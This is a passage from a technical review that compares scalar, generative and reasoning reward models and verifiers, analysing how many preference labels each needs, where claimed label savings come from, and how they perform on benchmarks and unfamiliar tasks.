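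Lee and colleagues compared this method, LatentRM, with four others built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The trained models all used the same set of about 43,000 prompts with ranked answers. The in-distribution column gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the predicted ranking matches the human one and −1 if it is reversed. RM-Bench tests whether models detect small differences in content when style varies.

| Model | In-distribution (τ) | RM-Bench (%) | PPE Correctness (%) |
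|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative, untrained | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Generative, trained | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Hybrid, critic rewarded for its own ratings | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The third and fourth rows nearly separate the effect of written analysis from that of a written verdict. Both critics were trained to give accurate ratings, but in the third row those ratings are the verdict, while in the fourth a scalar head produces the verdict from the critic's text. The scalar head does much better in distribution and on PPE Correctness, and about equally well on RM-Bench. So the analysis is valuable, but some of that value seems to be lost when the verdict is written as text. One reason may be that a rating between 0 and 10 is coarse, while a scalar head can express differences of any size.

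The comparison with the plain scalar model is harder to interpret, because that model reads one answer at a time and the others read all of them together. Much of its deficit also appears against the generative model without any preference training. On the maths items in RM-Bench, the scalar model scored 71.1%, the untrained generative model 85.0% and LatentRM 90.9%. On the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, however, the scalar model was the best of the five with 64.1%, and LatentRM scored 55.4%.

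LatentRM's own contribution is to reward the critic for helping the scalar model that reads its critiques. It scores 1.1 points higher than the simpler hybrid on RM-Bench and 0.2 points higher on PPE Correctness. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

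## Where the savings in preference labels come from

A method can reach a given accuracy with fewer preference labels for three reasons. The base model may judge answers well before it gets any labels. The method may learn from unlabelled text, or from text that a stronger model wrote. Or it may learn more from each label. Papers usually report one label count, which combines all three effects.

### The head start

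An untrained scalar model ranks about half of all pairs correctly. A prompted language model does much better. For example, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 85.4% on RewardBench as a zero-shot judge. If the target accuracy is 85%, this judge needs no labels and a scalar model needs some, so the ratio of the scalar model's label count to the judge's is infinite. A developer who wants 85% does save those labels, but the saving does not depend on how well the judge learns from labels.

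For a trained judge, the margin over guessing splits into two parts:

trained − 50 = (prompted − 50) + (trained − prompted)

The first part is the head start, and only the second can come from training. Four papers report both accuracies. *RM-R1* uses reinforcement learning to train a Qwen-2.5 model with 32 billion parameters as a judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains two Llama judges in a similar way. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge for text, images and video. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, on 2.5 million labelled samples from five kinds of judging task.

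| Judge | Test | Prompted | Trained | Share of the margin present before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RM-R1*, 32B | RewardBench | 85.8 | 91.4 | 86% |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 8B | RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 55% |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 70B | RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.3 | 82% |
| Jin and colleagues, 7B | Omni-RewardBench | 67.4 | 69.7 | 88% |
| Xu and colleagues, 20B | RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 99% |

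The 2.5 million samples in the last row brought little improvement on RM-Bench, a test that gpt-oss-20B could already do. The same training raised the model's score from 61.3 to 76.7 on When2Call, a test of judging tool use, and from 73.9 to 84.4 on ProcessBench, where the judge must find the faulty step in a maths solution. Labels seem to help most where the prompted judge is weak, so it makes sense to test that judge before paying annotators.

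The 70B judge of Whitehouse and colleagues also improved unevenly, gaining 7.2 points on PPE Correctness but only 0.4 on PPE Preference, which contains human votes between chatbots. Its training pairs contained no human preferences, which may explain the smaller gain.

Mahan and colleagues found with their untrained Llama that most of this head start depends on written reasoning. A single-token judge therefore starts much closer to a scalar model than a reasoning judge does.

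Part of the head start probably comes from preference labels too, because developers often train chat models on human feedback before releasing them. Wang and colleagues describe this training as undisclosed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so nobody outside Meta can count the labels it used. A scalar model built on the same checkpoint also benefits from those labels, through its hidden vectors.

### Practice on unlabelled answers

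The full *GRAM* recipe adds a training stage before the model gets any preference labels. Wang and colleagues give the model a prompt x and train it to write two answers, one after the other:

loss = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁)

No term in the loss depends on which answer is better. The first term trains the model to answer prompts, and the second trains it to predict one answer from another, which may teach it how answers to the same prompt tend to differ. The second stage trains the model to output "A" or "B", as in the single-token judges described earlier.

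The first stage raised the 3B model's accuracy from 65.3 to 68.4 on held-out data and from 78.8 to 82.1 on RewardBench. When the second stage used label smoothing, the gains were 3.9 and 3.4 points. In a separate ablation, skipping the first stage lowered RewardBench accuracy by 3.9 points, and dropping only the second term of its loss lowered it by 1.9. So about half of the benefit seems to come from that term, which trains the model to predict the second answer, and ordinary training in answering could account for the rest.

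The unlabelled data here were the same 400,000 pairs as in the second stage, with the labels hidden. The first stage therefore gave the model no new text, only an additional task on the same text and the computation to learn it. A scalar model could go through the same first stage before its output layer is replaced, but the *GRAM* baselines don't include a model trained this way. The closest baseline is the regularized scalar model, which also learns to predict text.

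Wang and colleagues then tested how well the first stage prepares a model for a new task, judging summaries. The models in the table all trained on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries but differed in their earlier training.

| Unlabelled training before the 5,000 labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| 100,000 general answer pairs, summaries removed | 67.4 |
| 100,000 general answer pairs, some of them summaries | 71.6 |
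| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7 |

The general data improved accuracy by 15.1 points, and the gain was still 10.9 points after GPT-4o filtered out everything related to summaries. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on having seen the new task.

The baseline in the first row makes the 15-point gain hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues call it a "vanilla" reward model and don't say whether it is scalar or generative. If it is generative, the gain comes from the unlabelled stage alone. If it is scalar, the gain also includes the effects of switching to generative output and reading both answers. The baseline's 56.5% is also very low for 5,000 labels. Razin and colleagues' scalar models reached 75% on general chat with 2,000. Summaries may be harder to judge, but almost any useful extra training would look impressive against a baseline this weak.

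In the better-known *GRAM* result, a model did nearly as well with 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries as with 92,000. Unlike the model in the table, it had completed both stages, so it had already learned from 400,000 general preference labels. Those labels probably explain much of why it did better with 3,000 task labels than the model in the table did with 5,000, although it had also trained on four times as many unlabelled pairs.

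In total, the adapted model used 403,000 preference labels, and the model it was compared with used 92,000. Someone who downloads the general labels for free can reasonably leave them out of the count. If they have to be collected, adapting the model still saves 89,000 labels on each new task of this size, but the total is lower only from the fifth task on. The adapted model is also about 2 points less accurate on each task.

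Wang and colleagues also report that a model trained with only the first stage, which uses no preference labels, performed comparably on RewardBench once they changed the prompt to force a verdict. They show the accuracy only in a chart. If the result is right, the 400,000 labels contributed less to *GRAM*'s RewardBench score than one would expect.

### What one label tells a reasoning judge

A preference label has two possible values, so it contains at most one bit of information. It contains less if the judge can already predict it, about 0.58 bits if the judge is 86% confident and right 86% of the time. The 64,000 labels in the reinforcement learning stage of *RM-R1* therefore contain at most 8 kilobytes of information, as much as a few pages of plain text. The judge has to learn from these labels how to write judgments hundreds of words long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes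 this as the main difficulty in training models to reason, since "one final reward supervises many tokens".

A scalar model gets the same single bit. The difference is that a reasoning judge can use it to grade several attempts. In *RM-R1*, the judge writes seven judgments of each pair and gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO then computes

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

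Suppose five of the seven verdicts are correct. The mean reward is then 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.90, so each correct judgment has an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.58. Training applies a judgment's advantage to every token in it. If one of the five correct judgments contains a misreading of the question but reaches the correct verdict by luck, training also makes that misreading more likely (a later section discusses flawed critiques that end in correct verdicts).

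When all seven verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the label. For a pair that the judge gets right 95% of the time, this happens in 70% of groups. As the judge improves, it learns from a smaller share of its labels.

Xu and colleagues use rejection sampling, a simpler method that resembles STaR-SFT. They have their judge generate four judgments of each pair, then train it on one of the correct ones, chosen at random. This filter is weak because there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that guessed at random would still produce at least one correct verdict for 15 out of 16 pairs.

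In both methods, the judge writes its own training text and the label is used only to select from it, so the additional signal comes from computation and from what the model could already do. There is also good evidence that some training methods can get more than others from the same labels. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on the same 22,000 pairs as EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with DPO. Their 8B judge, trained with GRPO, scored 59.8% on PPE overall, against 54.1% for EvalPlanner at the same size. At 70B, however, the lead was only 1.7 points on PPE, and EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench.

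A stricter reward may explain part of the gain. Whitehouse and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and reward it only if it picks the better answer both times. A judge that guesses earns this reward a quarter of the time instead of half, so luck has less influence on what it learns.

### Four judges trained by reinforcement learning

The best-known reasoning judges of 2025 differ widely in how much data they used. These judges come from the three papers already mentioned that use reinforcement learning and from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025).

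| Judge | Preference pairs | Judgments written by a teacher | Base model | Scalar model trained on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RM-R1* | about 72,000 | 8,700 | Qwen-2.5-Instruct, 7B to 32B | None |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | about 420,000 | None | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B to 32B | None in the main experiments |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | 22,000 | None | Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, Instruct | None in the main comparison |
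| Jin and colleagues | 10,000 | None | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Trained on 317,000 pairs, from another base model |

Many of these pairs did not need a human annotator. Whitehouse and colleagues made 17,000 of their 22,000 pairs by having a language model answer a distorted version of the user's request and counting that answer as the worse one. Each of the other 5,000 pairs contains a correct maths solution and an incorrect one. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, GPT-4o labelled 80,000 pairs, and another 180,000 come from questions with known answers, so a program can check the responses.

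The third column also leaves out what the base models learned from a teacher model. Those in *Reward Reasoning Model* had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, on 800,000 examples. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a 70B Llama that had the same kind of training but no training as a judge. On RM-Bench it scored 80.8%, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary Llama and 82.7% for their own judge, which was trained on 22,000 preference pairs. General reasoning text from a strong teacher thus gave most of the improvement that the preference pairs gave. It helped much less on RewardBench, where the model without judge training scored 86.9%, the ordinary Llama 85.4% and the judge 93.3%.

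*Reward Reasoning Model* and *RM-R1* each compare a reasoning judge with a control, a generative judge trained on the same pairs from the same base model to give its verdict without reasoning. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, at 32B, the reasoning judge scored 91.2% on RewardBench and the control 90.4%. The reasoning judge scored 7.4 points higher on code and maths but 4.0 points lower on Chat Hard. In *RM-R1*, the reasoning judge scored 91.4% on RewardBench and the control 90.9%, but on RMB the reasoning judge led by 7.1 points.

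The same control gives a rare measurement of how many labels a teacher can replace. The 32B judges in *RM-R1* had these scores, with the average taken over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB:

| Training | Preference pairs | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 8,700 | 88.8 | 76.6 |
| Verdicts only | 72,000 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Teacher's reasoning and verdicts | 8,700 | 89.0 | 79.2 |
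| Teacher's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 72,000 | 91.4 | 81.2 |

Without reasoning, increasing the training labels from 8,700 to 72,000 raised the judge's average score by only 0.8 points. A judge trained on 8,700 pairs with a teacher's reasoning beat the 72,000-label judge on average, but scored 1.9 points lower on RewardBench. So even within one paper, whether the teacher saved any labels depends on the benchmark.

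The results above don't compare a reasoning judge with a scalar model. Whitehouse and colleagues list two DeepSeek reward models that come closer to such a comparison. Both have 27 billion parameters and trained on 237,000 preference pairs. On the PPE benchmark, the scalar model scored 67.5% and the generative one 62.2%, which rose to 65.2% with 32 samples and a second reward model to weigh them. The scalar model also used less data, because the generative model had first trained on 1.27 million judging examples.

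The number of training pairs explains little of the variation between scalar models, so it is a poor basis for comparing them with judges. The 8B judge of Whitehouse and colleagues scores 59.8% on PPE, close to the 60.9% of ArmoRM, an 8B scalar model trained on a million pairs, 45 times as many as the judge. This comparison suggests an enormous saving, but the untrained Llama scores 55.5%, and another scalar model, with 27 billion parameters and 80,000 pairs, scores 55.6%.

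Jin and colleagues emphasize that their reasoning judge used only 3% of their data, but their Bradley-Terry model, which used all of it, did better. The published averages, 69.7% and 73.7%, cover different sets of tasks, but over the seven tasks that both models can do, the Bradley-Terry model averages 74.5%. It also leads by 4 to 10 points on each of the three kinds of task that were largely missing from the training data: answering questions about videos, generating 3D objects and editing images. Its base model was the weaker of the two base models when prompted to act as a judge, averaging 62.1% over the same seven tasks. Because the Bradley-Terry model had 32 times as many training pairs, the comparison doesn't test data efficiency, but it does show that a Bradley-Terry model can perform well on unfamiliar tasks.

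Learning curves for both kinds of model, trained from the same base on the same pairs, would be much more informative. Wang and colleagues provide short ones, with single-token judges and scalar models trained on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs. At both sizes, they report the split described earlier between held-back data and RewardBench. Two sizes are too few to estimate where the curves might cross, and a head start should matter most with far fewer than 40,000 pairs.

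### An account of every input

A fair account of a label saving lists four inputs for each method at the stated accuracy: preference labels (H), text written by a teacher (T), unlabelled text (U) and computation (C). If the methods differ only in H, the ratio of labels is the saving. If they differ in anything else, the inputs need prices:

cost = p_H·H + p_T·T + p_U·U + p_C·C

If the base models differ, the account should also give the accuracy of each as a prompted judge. Human and machine labels need separate prices. The table applies the rule to *GRAM*'s adaptation to summaries and to the 32B judge in *RM-R1*.

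| Input | *GRAM*, adapted to summaries | *RM-R1*, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 3,000 for the task, 400,000 general | About 72,000 |
| Teacher's text | None | 8,700 judgments |
| Unlabelled text | 400,000 answer pairs | None |
| Computation in training | One pass over the pairs for each stage, then two over the task labels | 448,000 sampled judgments per pass over 64,000 pairs |
| Computation per verdict | Two runs, one token each | One written judgment, up to 8,192 tokens |

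The method in the *GRAM* column replaces task labels mainly with other labels, while the method in the other column relies mainly on teacher models, which also needed labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first draft of each judgment and got about a quarter of them wrong. OpenAI's o3 then rewrote the wrong ones using the correct verdicts. Ye and colleagues' estimate of 40 pairs per critique and Khalifa and colleagues' figure of 1% of labels also involve replacing labels with a teacher's text, so the savings depend on the price of both.

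At invented prices of $1 per label and 10 cents per teacher judgment, the training data for the *RM-R1* judge that learned from 8,700 pairs with a teacher's reasoning would cost $9,570. The data for the judge that learned from 72,000 verdicts alone would cost $72,000. The first judge scores higher on the three-benchmark average and its data costs about $62,000 less, but it writes out its reasoning for every verdict. If that adds a tenth of a cent per verdict, the saving is gone after about 62 million verdicts. Filtering a dataset would never take that many, but continuously training large policies might.

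## Verifiers trained on right-or-wrong labels

Much of the evidence cited for generative reward models comes from maths problems, where each label marks a solution, or one step of it, as right or wrong. The scalar baseline is usually a discriminative verifier trained with binary cross-entropy, so the experiments don't directly test Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences. They are still relevant to the claims about label needs and performance on unfamiliar data, because some count labels and most test on harder problems or new subjects.

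### Correctness labels and preference pairs

Suppose a scalar verifier gives a correct solution the raw score z⁺ and an incorrect solution to the same problem the raw score z⁻. The two possible training losses are

binary cross-entropy = −log σ(z⁺) − log σ(−z⁻)

Bradley-Terry = −log σ(z⁺ − z⁻)

If the incorrect solution looks convincing, the verifier might score the correct solution 3 and the incorrect one 2. The Bradley-Terry loss is then 0.31 and the cross-entropy is 2.18, nearly all of it from the incorrect solution's positive score. Lowering both scores by 2.5 cuts the cross-entropy to 0.95 and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Cross-entropy therefore trains the verifier to separate right from wrong solutions at the same threshold on every problem, as well as to rank them. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking within a problem, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels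 might be a stronger baseline.

Counts of correctness labels and preference pairs aren't directly comparable. A problem with 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions has 32 correctness labels but yields 256 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Correctness labels are cheap when a program can compare the final answer with a known one, but labels for individual steps are expensive because a person usually has to read the solution.

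A judge that can solve a maths problem can work out the label itself, but it can't work out someone's preference between two poems that way, so maths is probably close to the best case for written reasoning.

### From grade-school maths to harder problems

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers on about 7,200 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions to each, or at most about 230,000 labels. They trained the discriminative baseline on correctness labels for the same task, so the experiment tests transfer to harder problems, not label savings. The baseline looks strong, since they searched many learning rates and regularization settings for it.

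The generative verifiers learned to solve problems as well as to check solutions:

loss = verification loss + λ × text-prediction loss on correct solutions

With λ set to 1/4, the second term improved verification in maths, though more solution data could make verification worse. The discriminative verifier had no such term.

A generative verifier that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately performed about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better. Most of the gain came from having the verifier write out its reasoning before answering. Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a correct reference solution when it wrote the maths assessments used for training. The reference matters because filtering assessments only by whether their verdicts are correct keeps a lot of bad reasoning.

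The trained verifier has no reference at test time, but it has learned to write out what each step should have been. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution uses $10 as the price of both services together, so it puts the bundle at $8. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated a price of $16, marked the step as incorrect and scored the solution 0.0015.

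The next table shows the percentage of problems solved in four maths subjects from the MMLU benchmark. The verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems, and each chose among 32 solutions.

| Subject | No verifier | Discriminative | Generative, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school maths | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College maths | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
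| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The generative verifier's lead over the discriminative verifier grows with difficulty, from 0.5 to 3.5 points. But the discriminative verifier also transfers well. In abstract algebra, it adds 12.1 points, compared with 15.6 for the generative verifier.

On competition problems from the MATH dataset, using the generative verifier to choose among 32 solutions raised the share solved from 28% to 44.6%. It matched the discriminative verifier's best result with 5 solutions instead of 32. Zhang and colleagues describe this 6.4-fold reduction as better sample efficiency, where "samples" means candidate solutions at test time, not training labels. However, the generative verifier wrote 32 assessments of each solution, or 160 in total, while the discriminative verifier ran only 32 times.

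### A "Yes" token with 2,600 labels

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, found a much larger advantage for a bare verdict token. They trained a 27-billion-parameter verifier on 2,591 labelled translations of word problems into formal logic and compared several of its outputs. The theorem prover Z3 supplied the labels by testing whether each translation was logically equivalent to a reference. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct translation scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

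| Output | How it scores a translation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | As a whole | 0.983 |
| New two-class layer | As a whole | 0.920 |
| Score per step, outcome labels | By its lowest-scoring step | 0.827 |
| Score per step, step labels | By its lowest-scoring step | 0.633 |

The "Yes" verifier ranks the incorrect translation higher in about 2% of comparisons, compared with 8% for the new layer. No teacher wrote any reasoning, so this is good evidence that using the pretrained output layer can reduce the number of labels needed. Zhang and colleagues saw little or no such advantage with perhaps 90 times as many labels, which would make sense if a new layer catches up once it has enough labels. However, Razin and colleagues found no general advantage with only 1,000 or 2,000 pairs. Their base models had at most 8 billion parameters, and perhaps the benefit depends on how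 good the base model already is at the task.

In the lower half of the table, scoring by steps hurt more than the new layer did. Singh and colleagues' main result is 0.961 for their final verifier, against 0.762 and 0.756 for two reward models with the same base. But those two baselines appear to score by steps, so the gap overstates the advantage of a generative output.

### One per cent of the step labels

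Khalifa and colleagues make the best-known claim about label savings. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, writes an assessment of every step in a maths solution. Its training labels come from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people marked each step of machine-written solutions as right or wrong.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, generated the training text by writing four assessments of each solution. The training set includes only assessments that were in the right format, were at most 4,096 tokens long and agreed with the human label on every step. Collection stopped at 1,000 of these, which cover about 8,100 step labels.

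The count leaves out labels used only to reject assessments, but including them changes little. When they later processed the whole dataset, they kept 65,000 assessments. If they sampled four for each of its 98,000 solutions, about one in six passed the filter. At that rate, 1,000 assessments require about 1,500 solutions and 11,000 labels, still under 2% of the 712,000 in PRM800K. The step labels were also important to the filter. When they filtered only on whether the final verdict was right, they kept 128,000 assessments but got a clearly worse verifier.

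Much of the saving comes from abilities the base models already had. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on olympiad problems. Random guessing scores 39.1. An output is unusable if, for example, it contains no verdict.

| Base model | F1, prompted | Unusable outputs | F1, trained | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
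| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

The smallest model went from far below chance to 76.3 after 1,000 examples. It probably learned mostly to finish its assessment and state a verdict in the right format, since 1,000 examples seem too few to teach it to check olympiad maths. The 14B model improved without any labels when the prompt asked it to find the first incorrect step before giving a verdict. Its score rose from 72.8 to 77.7 on these problems and from 67.8 to 76.6 on a second set, where training raised it to 85.7. Across the two sets, the better prompt gave between a third and a half of the gain from training.

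The discriminative baseline started from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. Khalifa and colleagues criticise discriminative verifiers for not using the language-modelling head, but according to their appendix, they trained this one to raise the probability of the token "+" after right steps and "-" after wrong ones. If this description is literally correct, the baseline is a single-token judge, and the experiment compares judging with and without reasoning rather than text output with a scalar score.

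The unfamiliar data were 86 physics questions at PhD level and 200 programming problems. ThinkPRM's leads of 8% and 4.5% amount to about 7 questions and 9 problems. With 86 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the physics result could easily be a few points too high or too low.

The appendix also reports that training ThinkPRM on 65,000 assessments instead of 1,000 improved its results on maths but lowered them somewhat on unfamiliar tasks. Heavy training on one subject therefore seems to hurt transfer even for a generative verifier. The discriminative baseline was trained on 98,000 maths solutions, and the out-of-distribution test doesn't include a version trained on fewer, so some of ThinkPRM's lead on physics and code may come from having trained less on maths.

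### Fourteen subjects

The most careful comparison of this kind is in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind LatentRM. They trained two discriminative and two generative verifiers from the same base model. In each pair, one judged the whole solution (an outcome verifier) and the other judged individual steps.

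In maths, the results mostly agree with those of the earlier papers. When choosing among 16 solutions, the generative verifiers did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative outcome verifier did slightly better than the generative step-level one.

They then trained on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. The training set had 5,750 questions, with 84,098 solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often each verifier picked a correct solution from 16 candidates on 2,063 test questions, separately for each model that wrote the candidates.

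| Solutions by | Majority vote | Discriminative, outcome | Discriminative, steps | Generative, outcome | Generative, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

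The generative outcome verifier scores highest in every row, beating the discriminative outcome verifier by an average of 3.6 points. With four solutions to choose from, the generative step-level verifier trails the discriminative outcome verifier by an average of 1.6 points, but with 16 it is level with both discriminative verifiers. Lee and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in calling it "not competitive".

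The model in the first row also wrote the training solutions, so that row is the familiar case. There, the generative outcome verifier beats the discriminative one by 5.0 points. On solutions by the other four models, it leads by 2.1 to 4.2 points. These leads aren't strictly comparable, because the room for improvement varies from row to row, but they don't suggest that the generative verifier's advantage grows when the solutions come from an unfamiliar model.

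Results on new question sets are more favourable to the claim. Without further training, the same verifiers chose answers to graduate-level science, medical exam and law exam questions. The generative outcome verifier did best on science, and both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones on medicine and law. The medical and legal tests used solutions from only two models, because the other models did worse than random guessing.

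Lee and colleagues also trained and tested separate verifiers on each subject alone, which cut the labels per verifier about fourteenfold on average. The discriminative verifiers got much worse, while the generative ones lost little and improved in some subjects. This is the study's best evidence on label savings, although the verifiers also lost any benefit from training on other subjects.

In all of these comparisons, the generative verifiers learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B, a later version of the model behind ThinkPRM's data, while the discriminative verifiers learned only from the labels. In the 14-subject experiments, QwQ-32B supplied 171,780 assessments for the outcome verifier and 94,156 for the step-level one (the previous section covers how to count such data). Some of the 3.6-point lead may therefore come from QwQ-32B's reasoning rather than from the generative method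 itself. The study doesn't include a scalar verifier that reads QwQ-32B's critiques, which would help to separate the two effects. The generative verifiers also averaged 10 sampled assessments per solution.

### Why judging step by step falls behind

Lee and colleagues give three reasons for the weakness of step-level verifiers outside maths.

The first is that errors accumulate. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps and accepts a solution only if every step passes. It accepts 86% of correct five-step solutions but only 54% of those with 20 steps. Their theoretical version treats a solution's score as the product of its step probabilities, so the errors in the logarithms add up over T steps:

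log(estimated score) − log(true score) = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

If the errors have an average variance of at least σ², are uncorrelated when more than k steps apart, and have covariances no lower than −ρ within that distance, then

expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) T

The bound grows with length if σ² is greater than 2kρ. For a generative verifier, random sampling adds to the variance. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on an outcome verifier's error that doesn't depend on length, but they assume that the variance of the error has such a bound, so the theorem doesn't explain why judging a long solution as a whole should be no harder than judging a short one.

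Step-level verifiers are also trained on data in which everything after the first mistake counts as wrong, even though a later step can correct the mistake and lead to the right answer. In the maths test set, 15.3% of solutions contained an incorrect step but reached the right answer, and the step-level verifiers did especially badly on them. The outcome verifiers did better. They used the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, since their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced those steps with steps from other solutions.

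The generative step-level verifier's improvement over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with more steps on average (correlation −0.61), which supports this explanation. For the discriminative step-level verifier, the correlation was only −0.06, although the theory predicts growing errors for both. With 14 subjects, a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be distinguishable from chance.

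The second reason is label noise. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled those in the 14-subject data. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels at random, the discriminative step-level verifier got much worse, while the generative one held up well. Filtering might explain the difference. If a flipped label contradicts the teacher's assessment, the filter discards that assessment, so the generative verifier never trains on the bad label.

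But the same filter causes the third problem, a shift in length. It keeps an assessment only if the assessment agrees with the labels on every step up to the first error. If the teacher and the labels agree on 90% of steps, the filter keeps 73% of assessments for a three-step solution and 21% for a 15-step solution, which shifts the training data toward shorter solutions. The filter kept 28% of the solutions for the step-level verifier (only 13.5% in engineering) and 51% for the outcome verifier.

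Lee and colleagues measure the shift with the Wasserstein distance, here the average number of steps by which solution lengths must change to turn the training distribution into the test distribution. Filtering increased the distance from 0.2 to 3.1 for the generative step-level verifier, and to 0.5 for the outcome verifier. The step-level verifier's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with a larger shift (correlation −0.63).

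An attempt to reduce the shift casts doubt on whether it causes most of the step-level verifier's weakness. A looser filter cut the distance by a third, to 2.0, and kept 45.5% of the solutions. Accuracy with 16 solutions rose by only 0.6 points, from 64.3 to 64.8 (scores are rounded), compared with 70.0 for the outcome verifier. Reducing the shift further might help more, but the step-level verifier also had only about half as many training assessments as the outcome verifier, which could explain some of the weakness.

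### Comparing verifiers at equal cost

In Lee and colleagues' tests, the generative outcome verifier took 0.057 seconds per solution and the discriminative one took 0.0005. A developer could use the time saved by the discriminative verifier to generate more solutions.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar verifier. Unusually for this literature, they trained it on correctness labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. The training set had 11,420 maths problems, each with one solution from each of ten models. For each problem, the loss compared every correct solution with every incorrect one, so a problem with five of each gave 25 pairs.

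The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Selection method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Highest verifier score | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Votes weighted by verifier score | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Average verifier score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1 | 65.6 |

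Picking the highest-scoring solution did worse than a majority vote on AIME, because one confident mistake among 32 solutions is enough to lose the problem. The last method guards against this. If n of the N solutions give a certain answer, its score is

average verifier score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

With 32 solutions, an answer that appears 12 times with an average of 0.6 gets 0.47, while one that appears twice with an average of 0.7 gets only 0.12. This method beat the majority vote by 2.5 points on AIME and 2.1 on GPQA. The verifier was therefore nearly as useful in science as in the subject it had trained on, which is a good result on unfamiliar data for a small Bradley-Terry model.

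The scalar verifier was compared with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters that was given the same kind of penalty for rare answers. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME problem took 1,434 seconds on one GPU. The scalar verifier scored them in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to check all 32 twice. The scalar method was more accurate than Heimdall with two checks per solution at every time budget below 22.5 minutes. Above that, extra solutions added little accuracy and Heimdall did better.

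The largest gap, 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, is weak evidence of the verifiers' quality, because Heimdall has only one solution to choose from at that budget. By the published timings, 13.8 minutes is enough to generate 16 solutions and score them with the scalar model, or to generate one solution and have Heimdall check it twice. At 15.7 minutes, Heimdall can check four solutions, and the gap falls to 2.8 points.

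The models also differ about twentyfold in size, so the experiment compares two practical options without isolating the effect of their designs. A generative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters would need much less compute than Heimdall, and ThinkPRM shows that one can work at that size. Montgomery and colleagues didn't test one that small, so the break-even point of 22.5 minutes applies only to this pair of verifiers.

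## Scalar models trained with better data and regularization

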